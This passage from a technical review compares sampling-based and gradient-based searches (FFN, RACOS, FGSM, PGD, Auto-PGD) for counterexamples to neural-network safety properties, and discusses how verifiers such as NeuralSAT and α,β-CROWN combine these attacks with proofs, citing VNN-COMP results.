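The other cuts do harm too, and no cut on x₁ between these two samples can raise the violating share. A cut at 5.5, for example, keeps three quarters of the box but only a quarter of the triangle, so the share falls from 1/32 to 1/96.

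A cut on x₂ would have raised its lower bound to somewhere between 4 and 5, and the violating share to at least 1/8. FFN picks between the two inputs at random, so with these samples it has a 1/6 chance of losing every counterexample in a single round.

The mistake comes from comparing two samples that differ in both inputs. The better sample has a lower x₁, so FFN treats low values of x₁ as promising. But the output rises with x₁, as the derivative at either point would have shown, and (4.5, 5) scores higher only because its x₂ is higher. With more inputs, two random samples usually differ in all of them, so comparing their values for one input is even less informative about that input's effect.

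RACOS can make the same bad cut, but it uses the result for only one sample. From these two points, with M = 1, it does well. A quarter of the time, it excludes (6, 4) with a cut on x₂, then fixes x₂ at 5 and leaves x₁ free. It then samples from the segment between (4, 5) and (6, 5), half of which violates the property. Over all possible cuts, RACOS has about a one in six chance of drawing a counterexample with its next sample.

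Restarts can help FFN when a bad cut was due to chance. They help less when the objective itself is misleading, as FFN's can be for property 2, because a new random seed changes the samples but not the objective.

### Later versions of RACOS

FFN builds on RACOS, the 2016 batch method, rather than SRACOS, the sequential version from 2017. SRACOS draws one point at a time and reuses stored points to learn the next box, so it can use each result immediately. *ZOOpt* (2018), a toolbox of derivative-free methods, uses SRACOS by default for continuous problems and offers RACOS as an option. The review *Derivative-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that SRACOS achieved higher total reward than CMA-ES, cross-entropy and Bayesian optimisation in training agents by trial and error.

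SRACOS might save FFN some queries, but not necessarily time. In reinforcement learning, each evaluation is a whole episode, and episodes often have to run one after another. But a program can run a small network on 150 inputs at once with a few matrix multiplications, so waiting for a full batch adds little time.

RACE-CARS, by Han and colleagues, carries a smaller region forward, as FFN does. At random times it shrinks the region around the best point found so far, and it confines the learned boxes to that region. Each shrink reduces the region's width by a fixed factor, whereas in FFN the width depends on where the negative samples lie. Unlike FFN, RACE-CARS keeps the safeguard of sampling from the whole original region with probability 1 − λ.

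Han and colleagues prove that this method has a smaller guaranteed maximum number of queries than the version without shrinking, as long as the boxes still contain some of the target. They tested it on four standard mathematical functions with 50 and 500 variables and on tuning language models through their outputs alone, but not on safety properties. They report that it was more efficient than SRACOS, CMA-ES and differential evolution. The method still suggests a simple repair for FFN, which could draw one sample in 20 from the whole of D and keep the rest of its loop unchanged.

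### Other ways to choose the next samples

RACOS is one of many sampling optimisers, and FFN could have used any of them. They differ mainly in how they use past results to choose new points.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws each batch of points from a normal distribution, which forms a cloud that is densest at the centre. It moves the centre towards the best points and stretches the cloud along directions that recently led to progress. It can therefore learn that two inputs should rise together, which a box with sides parallel to the axes can't represent.

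Differential evolution keeps a population of points. To propose a replacement for one of them, it takes another point and adds a scaled difference between two more. It then combines some coordinates of the result with the remaining coordinates of the original point. The proposal replaces the original only if it scores better. In the two-input example, half the difference between (5, 4) and (4, 2) is (0.5, 1). Adding this to (6, 4) gives (6.5, 5), which becomes (6, 5) after moving x₁ back to its limit. The output there is 16, so this single step finds a counterexample.

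The cross-entropy method draws a batch from a probability distribution, keeps the best few samples and fits the distribution to them before drawing again. With a Gaussian distribution, which Yu and colleagues mention as one option, it behaves like FFN without hard boundaries, because points far from the good samples become unlikely but keep a nonzero probability.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the objective at untried points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then chooses a point where the prediction is good or the uncertainty is large. Unlike the other methods, it uses the size of the objective values as well as their order, so the scaling of the objective can affect it. Fitting the model takes much longer than running a small network, so the method is better suited to problems where each query is a driving simulation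 than to those where a query takes a fraction of a millisecond.

Yu and colleagues compared RACOS with CMA-ES and two other optimisers on two test functions with up to 1,000 variables, allowing 30 queries per variable. RACOS's results worsened most slowly as the number of variables grew. However, one of the functions was the sum of (xᵢ − 0.2)² over all the variables, which is ideal for a method that changes one coordinate at a time, because moving any coordinate closer to 0.2 improves the total, whatever the others are. This isn't guaranteed in a neural network, where the effect of one input usually depends on the rest.

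They also compared RACOS with a gradient-based method, the concave-convex procedure, at fitting a classifier with a non-convex loss. On one of the two datasets, images of handwritten digits with 256 features, the gradient-based method did best when the objective was nearly convex, meaning that it had almost a single valley. RACOS did better than the gradient-based method as the objective became less convex, even though RACOS was limited to 40 queries per variable and the gradient-based method ran until it converged.

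## The case for gradients: following the slope to a violation

To train a network, developers compute how its error changes with each weight, then move every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A gradient-based attack instead keeps the weights fixed, computes how the objective changes with each input, and moves the inputs towards a violation. The gradient is the list of these rates of change, so a single gradient gives a direction for every input.

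Supporters also argue that neural networks suit gradient-based search. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) observes that designers made ReLU and similar units nearly linear because this makes training easier. Even with sigmoid networks, developers try to keep most neurons on the nearly straight part of the curve. If the output is close to linear around a point, the slope there predicts the output well at points some distance away.

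Shriver and colleagues add the practical argument that attacks already run on networks that verifiers can't handle. On DroNet, the drone network with 40,000 inputs, the verifiers of the time either failed to run or couldn't finish in reasonable time.

### What a gradient costs

The obvious way to measure slopes, called finite differences, is to nudge one input at a time. In the two-input example, the output is x₁ + 2·x₂, which is 8 at (4, 2). Raising x₁ by 0.01 gives 8.01, so its slope is 1. Raising x₂ by 0.01 gives 8.02, so its slope is 2. This takes one query at the starting point and one more for each input, or n + 1. That is 6 queries for an ACAS Xu network and 40,001 for DroNet. The method is also inexact. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Look Inside the Black Box* that a very small nudge increases the rounding error, while a large one approximates the slope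 poorly.

Backpropagation, also known as reverse-mode differentiation, finds all the slopes together:

1. Run the network forwards and record which neurons are active.
2. Start at the output with a slope of 1.
3. Work back through the layers, multiplying the slopes by the weights. An active ReLU neuron passes its slope back unchanged, and an inactive one passes back 0.
4. Add up the slopes that arrive at each input. These sums are the gradient.

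At (4, 2), both hidden neurons are active. Each takes one input with a weight of 1, and their output weights are 1 and 2, so the gradient is (1, 2).

For a layer with weight matrix W, the forward pass multiplies by W and the backward pass multiplies by its transpose, which takes about the same amount of work. The gradient therefore costs about as much as two queries. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, so all five slopes take roughly 26,000 multiplications. (Training costs more because it also needs a slope for every weight.)

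Mathematicians have proved more general limits on the computation a gradient requires, known as the cheap gradient principle. In *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*, Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) count each arithmetic operation and each ReLU as one step. They prove that computing the output and its gradient together takes at most five times as many steps as computing the output alone, however many inputs there are. The factor of 5 comes from operations with two arguments, such as addition. These take one step in the forward pass, then a multiplication and an addition for each argument in the backward pass. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), citing a textbook by Griewank and Walther, puts the factor below 6 and typically between 2 and 3.

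The principle goes back to a 1983 paper by Baur and Strassen, from which later authors quote different constants. Bolte and colleagues give 5, as does *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) for polynomials. Gasnikov and colleagues give 3, but explain that this figure covers only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a constant. The factor of 5 is the more useful limit here, because almost every multiplication in a trained network is by a fixed weight, and the narrower count would leave out most of the computation.

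Backpropagation needs memory, because the backward pass uses results from the forward pass. Memory is a bottleneck in training large networks, but for an ACAS Xu network the program only has to store which of the 300 neurons were active. Backpropagation also needs the list of operations that produced the output, so it can't run on a physical measurement or an outside simulator. Each backward pass gives the slopes of one number, so a property that compares five outputs would need five passes, unless the tool first combines the comparisons into a single objective, as DNNF's sum and the satisfaction function do.

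Backpropagation saves more computation when a network has more inputs. For ACAS Xu, a gradient takes about as much computation as 2 queries with backpropagation and 6 with finite differences, so a tool with no access to the weights could still follow slopes with a reasonable amount of computation. For DroNet, finite differences would take about 20,000 times as much computation as backpropagation.

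### ReLU's corners

Das and Mohalik chose sampling partly to avoid computing derivatives, but backpropagation computes them quickly and automatically. They also objected that ReLU has no derivative at some inputs, which is true but rarely affects a search.

A ReLU neuron has a corner where its weighted sum is exactly 0. With two inputs, the corners of a first-layer neuron form a straight line, which has no area, so a random point lands on it with probability zero. Deeper neurons produce bent lines, or bent surfaces with more inputs, but the points where the whole network lacks a derivative still take up no volume. In the two-input example, the corners are at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, both outside the box.

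If a search lands on a corner, the software still returns a number. Bolte and colleagues define ReLU's slope as 0 when its input is 0. With this convention, backpropagation gives the true gradient at almost every input, and the limit of 5 on computation still applies.

However, the slope that the convention assigns at a corner can be wrong. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but at x = 0 the convention gives 0 + 0 = 0, and a search that started there would not move. Gasnikov and colleagues describe a derivative, developed by Yurii Nesterov, that follows the chain rule exactly even at corners. The general method for computing it takes time proportional to the number of inputs, so it would be practical for ACAS Xu but not for images.

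A falsifier usually doesn't need this extra care. It runs the network on every new input and checks φ, so a wrong slope may waste a step but can't produce a false counterexample. Starting from a slightly different point normally restores the true slope. Slopes that are zero or misleading over a whole area, like those of a step function, are a more serious problem.

### One signed step

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for image classifiers. It allows each input to change by at most ε and computes

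x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J(x)).

J is the quantity the attack is meant to increase, usually the classifier's loss. ∇J(x) is its gradient at x, which gives a slope for each coordinate of x, and the sign function replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0. Each coordinate with a nonzero slope therefore moves by the full ε, however small the slope.

This is the best possible move if J is linear. Suppose the slopes are w₁, …, wₙ and the changes to the inputs are η₁, …, ηₙ. Then J changes by w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ. Each term is at most ε·|wᵢ|, and it reaches that limit when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ.

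The same formula shows why gradients become more valuable as the number of inputs, n, grows. If every slope has size m, the signed step raises J by ε·m·n. Choosing +ε or −ε at random for each input typically raises or lowers J by about ε·m·√n, with an average change of 0. The signed step therefore changes J about √n times as much as a typical random step, which is about 2 times for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 200 times for the 40,000 inputs of DroNet.

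A safety property often covers a wide box of inputs, so a single step can cross the whole box. In the two-input example, the gradient at (4, 2) is (1, 2), and both signs are positive. The range of x₁ is 2 wide and the range of x₂ is 4 wide, so a full-width step leads to (6, 6). Moving x₂ back to its upper limit gives (6, 5), where the output of 16 violates the property. The search used one gradient and one further query, which together take about as much computation as three queries, while uniform sampling needs 32 queries on average.

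Any other starting point in the box would also have led to (6, 5), because both slopes are positive everywhere. A linear function is the best case for a gradient-based attack because its slopes never change and their signs always point to the corner of the box with the highest output.

In real networks, though, the slopes can change whenever a neuron switches between active and inactive. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight path from an image to its FGSM version and found that it crossed many linear pieces. FGSM's directions tended to cross more pieces than random directions did. This is evidence against the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear around each image. The attack can still work, since a signed step can reach a counterexample after crossing many pieces.

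### Smaller steps and random starts

A small change to the example is enough to defeat FGSM. Add a third hidden neuron, ReLU(x₂ − 4.7), with an output weight of −10, so that the output becomes

x₁ + 2·x₂ − 10·ReLU(x₂ − 4.7).

Nothing changes while x₂ is below 4.7. Above 4.7, the slope for x₂ is −8 instead of 2. The counterexamples now form a thin triangle with vertices (6, 4.5), (5.6, 4.7) and (6, 4.75). Its area is 0.05, so the violating share is 0.05/8, or 1/160. A full-width step from (4, 2) still lands on (6, 5), but the output there is now 13, which is safe.

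Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single large step with many small ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM) recomputes the gradient after every step:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α·sign(∇J(xₖ))).

Here α is the step size, and Clip moves any input that has left its permitted range back to the nearest limit. On images with 256 brightness levels, they changed each pixel by one level per step. When they allowed each pixel to change by up to 16 levels in total, they took 20 steps.

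In the modified example, suppose each step moves each input by a tenth of its range, 0.2 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂. Starting from (4, 2), six steps lead to (5.2, 4.4), where the output is 14. The seventh step goes past the ridge at 4.7 to (5.4, 4.8). The slope for x₂ is negative there, so the eighth step takes x₂ back to 4.4. After ten steps the search is at (6, 4.4), with an output of 14.8. From then on it alternates between that point and (6, 4.8), where the output is 14.6, and never reaches 15.

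The search has trouble converging here because its signed steps stay the same size as it approaches the top. It isn't stuck on a lower peak, since this function has only one. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) makes the more general point that signed steps can fail to converge even on convex functions, which have a single valley.

PGD adds random starting points to BIM. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, sets out the version that researchers commonly use on images. With a general box D in place of the small box around an image, it works as follows:

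1. Draw a starting point x₀ at random from D.
2. Compute xₖ₊₁ = Π_D(xₖ + α·sign(∇J(xₖ))), where Π_D moves a point to the nearest point of D. For a box, this is the same as clipping each input.
3. Repeat step 2 for a fixed number of steps.
4. Restart from a new random point and keep the best result.

Durgule measures robustness with 20 steps and three restarts, and sets α to a quarter of the largest permitted change. The version of DNNF that competed in 2021 used its own implementation of PGD, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021).

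A random start helps in the modified example because it changes where the search crosses the ridge. With steps of 0.4, a tenth of the range, each run eventually alternates between a value of x₂ just below 4.7 and another just above it. At x₁ = 6, any x₂ between 4.5 and 4.75 gives a counterexample. That interval is 0.25 long, so a random start succeeds with probability 0.25/0.4, or 5/8, as long as the program checks φ at every step. Three runs find a counterexample about 95% of the time.

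A run of 20 steps takes about as much computation as 40 queries, and the search needs 1.6 runs on average. That makes an average of at most 64 queries' worth, compared with 160 queries for uniform sampling. This is a much smaller factor than in the linear case, where the gradient needed 3 queries' worth and sampling needed 32. Random starts don't help FGSM here, because its full-width step always ends at (6, 5) or (6, 1), and both are safe.

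### Refinements in current use

Madry and colleagues, who introduced PGD, argued that it reliably approximates the worst case among attacks that use gradients. Their evidence, as Durgule recounts, was that runs from many random starts reached similarly high losses. Later results from Croce and Hein count against this. They assembled a stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack, and many models that had seemed robust did much worse against it, so the earlier tests must have missed many counterexamples.

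PGD is still the usual starting point. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes PGD and its successor Auto-PGD as almost universal benchmarks for robustness. Most improvements to PGD change the step size, the starting points or the objective.

Auto-PGD, which is part of AutoAttack, adjusts its step size as it runs. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), its first step is 2ε, the full width of the permitted region. At certain checkpoints it tests whether to halve the step, and each time it halves the step, it returns to the best point found so far. In the modified example, this would get the search unstuck from between (6, 4.4) and (6, 4.8). The best point is (6, 4.4), and a half-sized step from there leads to (6, 4.6), where the output is 15.2.

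Auto-PGD also uses momentum, so each step includes part of the previous one. This reduces some of the back-and-forth movement when a slope keeps changing sign. OVAL, a verifier in the 2021 competition, used an earlier version of FGSM with momentum to look for counterexamples.

An attack can also give each input its own step size. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* replaces the sign with AdaGrad scaling, which divides each slope by the square root of the sum of its squared past values. An input that has already had steep slopes moves in smaller steps. In the modified example, the first step at the slope of −8 would be longer than the one before it, but later steps in x₂ at the slope of 2 would be shorter.

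Steps can also be too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested attacks on cybersecurity classifiers that use tabular data. With the conventional step of 0.01, PGD was weaker than FGSM, the attack it is meant to refine. PGD overtook FGSM once the step reached about 0.05, and the paper recommends setting the step separately for each size of region. This matters for safety properties, whose boxes can be much wider than the small regions around images. If DNNF has rescaled an input to run from 0 to 1, a search with 20 steps of 0.01 can cover only a fifth of that range.

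**Starting points.** Starting points drawn uniformly at random may still produce similar outputs, especially if the network's outputs change little over most of the input box. A search can instead choose starting points that spread out the outputs. It assigns random weights to the outputs, takes a few gradient steps to increase their weighted sum, and begins the main attack from the resulting point. Each restart uses new weights to reach a different starting point, which requires a few extra gradient computations.

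**Objective.** Cross-entropy loss takes no account of how the probability is divided among the wrong classes. Liu and colleagues show how this can mislead an attack, using two altered versions of the same image:

| | Correct class | Highest wrong class | Loss | Attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | No |
| Version 2 | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | Yes |

An attack that maximises the loss selects version 1 because its correct class has a lower probability. But the network still classifies version 1 correctly, since the remaining probability is spread over nine wrong classes and none of them exceeds the correct class. FFN makes a similar mistake on ACAS Xu property 2.

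The remedy is a margin objective, which is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, or the same difference between probabilities. It's positive exactly when a wrong class scores highest. This is the satisfaction function of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues with the sign reversed. Liu and colleagues found that an attack on the margin alone tends to get stuck, so their method works in stages, each starting from the previous stage's result. The first stage lowers the probability of the correct class, and later stages push down competing classes so that the highest wrong class can gain. They report that this attack is stronger than earlier gradient-based attacks and takes less computation.

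The conflict in the table can't arise in the networks that DNNF builds. They have only two outputs, s and 0, so when the probability of one class falls, the other's rises by the same amount. Since s is never negative, the loss can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, and it reaches that value exactly when s is 0 and the input is a counterexample. The problem of scale remains, because the slope of the loss can round to zero when s is large.

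Auto-PGD's alternative loss, the difference of logits ratio, divides the margin between the raw scores by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it. DNNF's networks have no third score, so this loss can't be applied to them directly.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with both losses and adds an attack called FAB, which looks for the boundary between classes. Its last component, Square Attack, uses no gradients. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) explains that Square Attack changes randomly selected squares of the image and needs only the network's outputs, so it can still make progress when the gradients are useless.

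## The case for running both before a proof attempt

AutoAttack already combines gradient-based attacks with one that uses no gradients. Some verifiers run both a sampler and a gradient-based attack, then attempt a proof if neither finds a counterexample. Supporters of this order argue that the two searches fail on different problems, and that both take little computation compared with a proof. *Optimization by Directional Attacks* (Bouchet and Vidal, 2025) says that verification usually takes orders of magnitude more computation than an attack.

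### Why the two searches fail on different problems

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, explain their verifier, NeuralSAT, with a small network that is also useful for comparing the searches. Its inputs are x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and its output is −h₁ + h₂ − 1. The highest output is −0.5, at the corner (1, 2).

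PGD reaches that corner only if it starts in the quarter of the box where h₂ is active. From anywhere else, it ends in the region at the corner (1, −2) where both neurons are inactive, so the output is −1 and the gradient is zero.

Now take the property "the output is at most L" for three values of L:

| L | Violating share | Average uniform draws | PGD runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.51 | 1/120,000 | 120,000 | 1 in 4 |
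| −0.75 | 1/192 | 192 | 1 in 4 |
| −1.1 | 3/25 | about 8 | all |

Four PGD runs of 20 steps take about as much computation as 160 queries. PGD needs far less computation than sampling at the first limit and about the same amount at the second. At the third, sampling needs eight random draws on average. How much computation uniform sampling needs depends on the size of the violating region, while for PGD it depends on the size of the area from which gradient steps lead there. Neither size is known in advance, which is a reason to try both methods.

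The benefit of adding a second search depends on how often both searches miss the same violated properties. Suppose the sampler misses 20% of the violated properties and PGD misses 10%. If the failures are independent, the pair misses only 2%. If the sampler also misses every property that PGD misses, the pair still misses 10%, and running the sampler has only added computation.

### NeuralSAT: sampler, PGD, proof

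NeuralSAT runs the sampler first. Duong and colleagues cite the FFN paper for this attack and the RACOS paper for the optimisation method behind it. If the sampler finds no valid counterexample, NeuralSAT runs PGD. If both attacks fail or exceed a preset time limit, it begins the proof search. (The paper's introduction says that NeuralSAT lacks the "fast-path optimizations" of other tools, but its later account of the implementation describes these attacks as exactly that.)

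The proof search treats each neuron's state, active or inactive, as a true-or-false variable, and it borrows its strategy from programs that solve logical formulas. Duong and colleagues demonstrate it on the small network with the property that the output is at most 0:

1. Over the whole box, h₁ is between 0 and 2.5 and h₂ is between 0 and 2. The output is therefore at most 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, which doesn't settle the question.
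2. NeuralSAT assumes that h₂ is inactive. The output is then at most −1, so this case has no counterexamples. NeuralSAT records that h₂ must be active in any counterexample.
3. If h₂ is active, x₁ + x₂ is above 1, which forces h₁ to be at least 0.5. The output is at most −0.5 + 2 − 1 = 0.5, which is still too high for a proof, but h₁ must now be active too.
4. With both neurons active, the output is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3. Its maximum is −0.5, so the property holds.

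Both attacks would have used up their budgets on this property and found nothing. If the limit had been −0.51 instead of 0, step 4 would have led to the counterexample at (1, 2). The proof search can therefore also find counterexamples that the attacks miss.

Duong and colleagues tested NeuralSAT on 683 combinations of network and property, 136 of which had known counterexamples. NeuralSAT found a counterexample for all 136, the verifier α,β-CROWN for 133, and the verifier MN-BaB for 116. NeuralSAT proved fewer properties than α,β-CROWN (411 against 452). No tool could settle 94 of the combinations, so some of those may have counterexamples too.

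These counts combine the sampler, PGD and the proof search, so you can't tell from them whether the sampler found anything that PGD would have missed. The paper's ablation study, which switches off part of the tool to measure its effect, concerns restarts in the proof search. All 60 properties it uses hold, so no attack could have succeeded on them.

### α,β-CROWN and NNV

Duong and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN also tries to falsify a property before it attempts a proof. The developers' description of the tool in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, covers only the proof. α,β-CROWN computes linear upper and lower bounds on the outputs. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem by input range or neuron state and bounds each case again. It tightens the bounds by gradient ascent, so the proof uses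 gradients too.

NNV, from Vanderbilt University, searches without a gradient-based attack. Its developers adapt the details to each benchmark, but the usual order is:

1. Run the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs and stop if one is a counterexample.
2. Compute a rough set that contains every possible output. If the whole set satisfies φ, the property holds.
3. If the set is too large to decide, compute a tighter one.
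4. Where possible, compute the exact set of outputs, and continue until the property is settled or time runs out.

For larger networks, NNV has another method, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

### Results from the 2025 competition

In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 benchmarks in the regular track. α,β-CROWN found the most counterexamples, with 1,082, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,055 and PyRAT with 1,018. No other tool found more counterexamples than α,β-CROWN on any benchmark. α,β-CROWN also proved 1,493 properties. About 60% of its counterexamples came from the safeNLP benchmark, which tests small sentence classifiers.

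SobolBox was the only entrant that never attempts a proof. DNNF, in 2021, also only searched for violations. SobolBox spreads sample points evenly over the input box with a Sobol sequence, then improves the most extreme ones with L-BFGS-B, a local optimiser that uses gradients. It treats the network as a black box, so it presumably estimates the gradients from extra queries.

The table gives the number of counterexamples found on some of the benchmarks. A dash means that the tool did not compete.

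| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | NNV | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 47 | 39 | 43 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 647 | 645 | 176 | 215 |
| SAT ReLU | 2–100 | 50 | 50 | 16 | 10 |
| Collins RUL | 400–800 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 29 | 25 | 0 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 38 | 37 | 1 | – |

NNV did well on Collins RUL, which estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts. Collins RUL has a large number of inputs, but many of its properties let only 2 to 16 of them vary, so the search space is much smaller than the full input space.

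The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks, much like the hardness proof of Katz and colleagues. Its counterexamples are isolated points where every input is exactly 0 or 1. These points have no volume, so uniform sampling would essentially never hit one. NNV probably found its 16 counterexamples by testing corners of the input box or in its later stages.

The table doesn't show how much the attacks contributed, because the tools also differ in their proof methods and hardware, and the results don't record which stage found each counterexample. The best hint that the searches complement each other comes from ml4acopf, a benchmark on electrical power networks. Its developers adjusted the properties until a simple PGD attack with a fixed random seed found no counterexamples. SobolBox then found three and α,β-CROWN found five. This is only weak evidence for sampling, because a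 stronger PGD attack might also have found these counterexamples, and SobolBox uses slopes after its first samples.

SoundnessBench gives a clearer reason to continue to a proof attempt. Each of its 50 properties has a counterexample, some planted where PGD has difficulty finding them. α,β-CROWN found all 50, while NeuralSAT found 30 and wrongly reported that 12 other properties hold. But the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, so it knew the design in advance.

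### How the competition scores counterexamples

A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing for a timeout. There was no bonus for speed in 2025, so the scores don't show which search is faster. According to Duong and colleagues, the 2022 rules gave 10 points to a counterexample from a tool's main search algorithm but only 1 to a counterexample from an external attack. In their own comparison, they gave every counterexample 1 point because the other tools didn't report how they found theirs. They suspect that this put NeuralSAT at a disadvantage. If every counterexample had earned 10 points, NeuralSAT would still have come second, 380 points behind α,β-CROWN instead of 407.

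Because of rounding differences between machines, the 2025 organisers published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepts a counterexample if it misses a violation by up to 10⁻⁶.

The choice of tolerance matters a great deal for SobolBox, which may report that a property holds when its search finds nothing. On safeNLP, switching from no tolerance to the small one changed 382 of its "holds" answers from correct to wrong, and its total fell from 6,950 points to −54,170. With no tolerance, even NeuralSAT's 12 wrong claims on SoundnessBench earned points.

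Kaulen and colleagues suggest research into counterexamples that remain valid on different hardware. Searching on the satisfaction function of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues could help find them.

### The cost when the property holds

When a property holds, every attack query is wasted. On NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks for database and video-streaming systems, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties, so there were no counterexamples to find. Attacks are even less useful on the vision-transformer benchmark, ViT, because its developers removed every image for which PGD found a counterexample with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts. That search takes about as much computation as 200,000 queries per image. None of the three tools that competed on ViT found a counterexample, so another round of PGD would only have reduced the 100 seconds available for each proof.

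A simple calculation gives the most time worth spending on an attack. Let A be the time for the attack, P the time for a proof attempt, and h the share of all properties for which the attack finds a counterexample. Running the attack first takes A + (1 − h)·P on average, compared with P for going straight to the proof. It saves time if

A < h·P.

If a sampler finds 39 counterexamples, the same number that NNV reported, among the 186 ACAS Xu properties, then h is 0.21. If each proof attempt takes the full time limit of 116 seconds, the sampler saves time when it takes less than about 24 seconds per property.

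A second attack can save less time, because only eight of the 147 remaining properties have counterexamples. Even if it finds all eight, h is only 0.054, so the attack must take less than about 6 seconds to be worth running. These figures overstate the time an attack saves, because a good verifier often finishes long before the time limit and may find the counterexample itself.

FFN's limit of 60 seconds would therefore be far too long for a first stage here. On the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, it would use up to 8,340 seconds, or about 2.3 of the six hours available. On safeNLP, the 20-second time limit would expire before the proof began. Combining the methods makes most sense when the attacks are short or run on spare hardware during the proof search.

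### Attacking a trained copy of a system

Gradient-based attacks can also help to falsify systems that have no usable gradients, such as the simulated cars of Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues. The trick is to train a neural network to imitate the system, then attack the network. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, do this in a tool called FLEXIFAL. Ray is also one of the developers of FFN. The method works as follows:

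1. Simulate the system many times from random starting states. Divide each simulation into k equal intervals and hold the control inputs at random constant values during each one.
2. Record the system's state at regular times. Each record pairs the starting state, the control inputs and the time with the resulting state.
3. Train a ReLU network, called a surrogate, to predict the resulting state from the rest.
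4. Search the surrogate for a counterexample, either with attacks such as FGSM and PGD through DNNF, or with verifiers through DNNV.
5. Run the candidate on the real system. If it's a true violation, report it. Otherwise, add a constraint that excludes it and return to step 4, until time runs out.

Suppose a car model has three state variables and two controls, throttle and brake, and k is 10. The surrogate then has 3 + 2·10 + 1 = 24 inputs. A thousand 10-second simulations, recorded every tenth of a second, provide 101,000 training records. The attacks can then query the surrogate instead of running a new simulation each time.

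Step 5 keeps the method sound, because every reported counterexample is a violation by the system itself. But a proof that the surrogate is safe doesn't guarantee that the system is safe. If the surrogate's error is never more than e, a candidate that violates a limit by more than e on the surrogate must also violate it on the system, but a candidate that barely crosses the limit may not. DNNF does not reward larger violations, so it may produce many candidates that turn out not to be violations on the system.

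Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that training the surrogate and searching it take considerable computation. They choose the network's size by trial and error, based on how often it leads to counterexamples on a fixed set of problems. A fair comparison with direct sampling would have to count those trials as well as the training simulations. To search with less computation, FLEXIFAL can instead train a decision tree, which splits the inputs into ranges through a series of simple tests. It can then look for several counterexamples in the ranges associated with violations.

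### Alternating attacks with direct search

NeuralSAT runs its two attacks one after the other. Bouchet and Vidal instead alternate between an attack and a derivative-free search, each working from the best point found so far. They aim to maximise a function f of a network's outputs, possibly with constraints. To falsify ACAS Xu property 1, for example, f would be the clear-of-conflict score.

Each round starts with an attack step. The gradient of f gives the direction in which the outputs should move, and a standard attack, FGSM or PGD, looks for a small input change that moves them that way. The algorithm then takes direct search steps, which compare trial points near the best one so far and don't need gradients. It uses the covering direct search method, which is guaranteed to approach a local solution in the long run under mild assumptions.

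Direct search can find a violation after a gradient-based attack gets stuck, as PGD with fixed steps did in the earlier example with a ridge at x₂ = 4.7. Starting from (6, 4.4), a simple direct search tries moving each input up or down by 0.4 and finds no improvement inside the box. It then halves the step to 0.2 and reaches the violation at (6, 4.6) after at most six queries.

The attack step can also go wrong because of its loss function. Bouchet and Vidal give an example in which the attack should raise the first of two outputs without changing the second. Changing the first output by −0.1 and the second by −1 reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.69 to 0.58, so the change counts as progress even though the first output has fallen. They correct this by measuring only the part of the change in the desired direction.

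In experiments on three problems, Bouchet and Vidal found that the attack step was unreliable alone but contributed significantly to the combined method, which was as reliable as derivative-free methods and faster. None of the problems involved searching for safety violations, but the design would apply there too. When f has corners, as the satisfaction function does, they suggest estimating its slopes by finite differences. This needs no extra queries to the network, because f takes the network's outputs as its input.

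## Does sampling work for any activation function?

Das and Mohalik argue that FFN applies to networks with general activation functions because it only samples. FFN can run on any network, since all it needs is a program that returns the outputs, but whether it will find a counterexample when one exists depends on how the objective varies across the input region. Their experiments don't show how reliably FFN finds counterexamples with other activation functions, because all 45 of their networks use ReLU.

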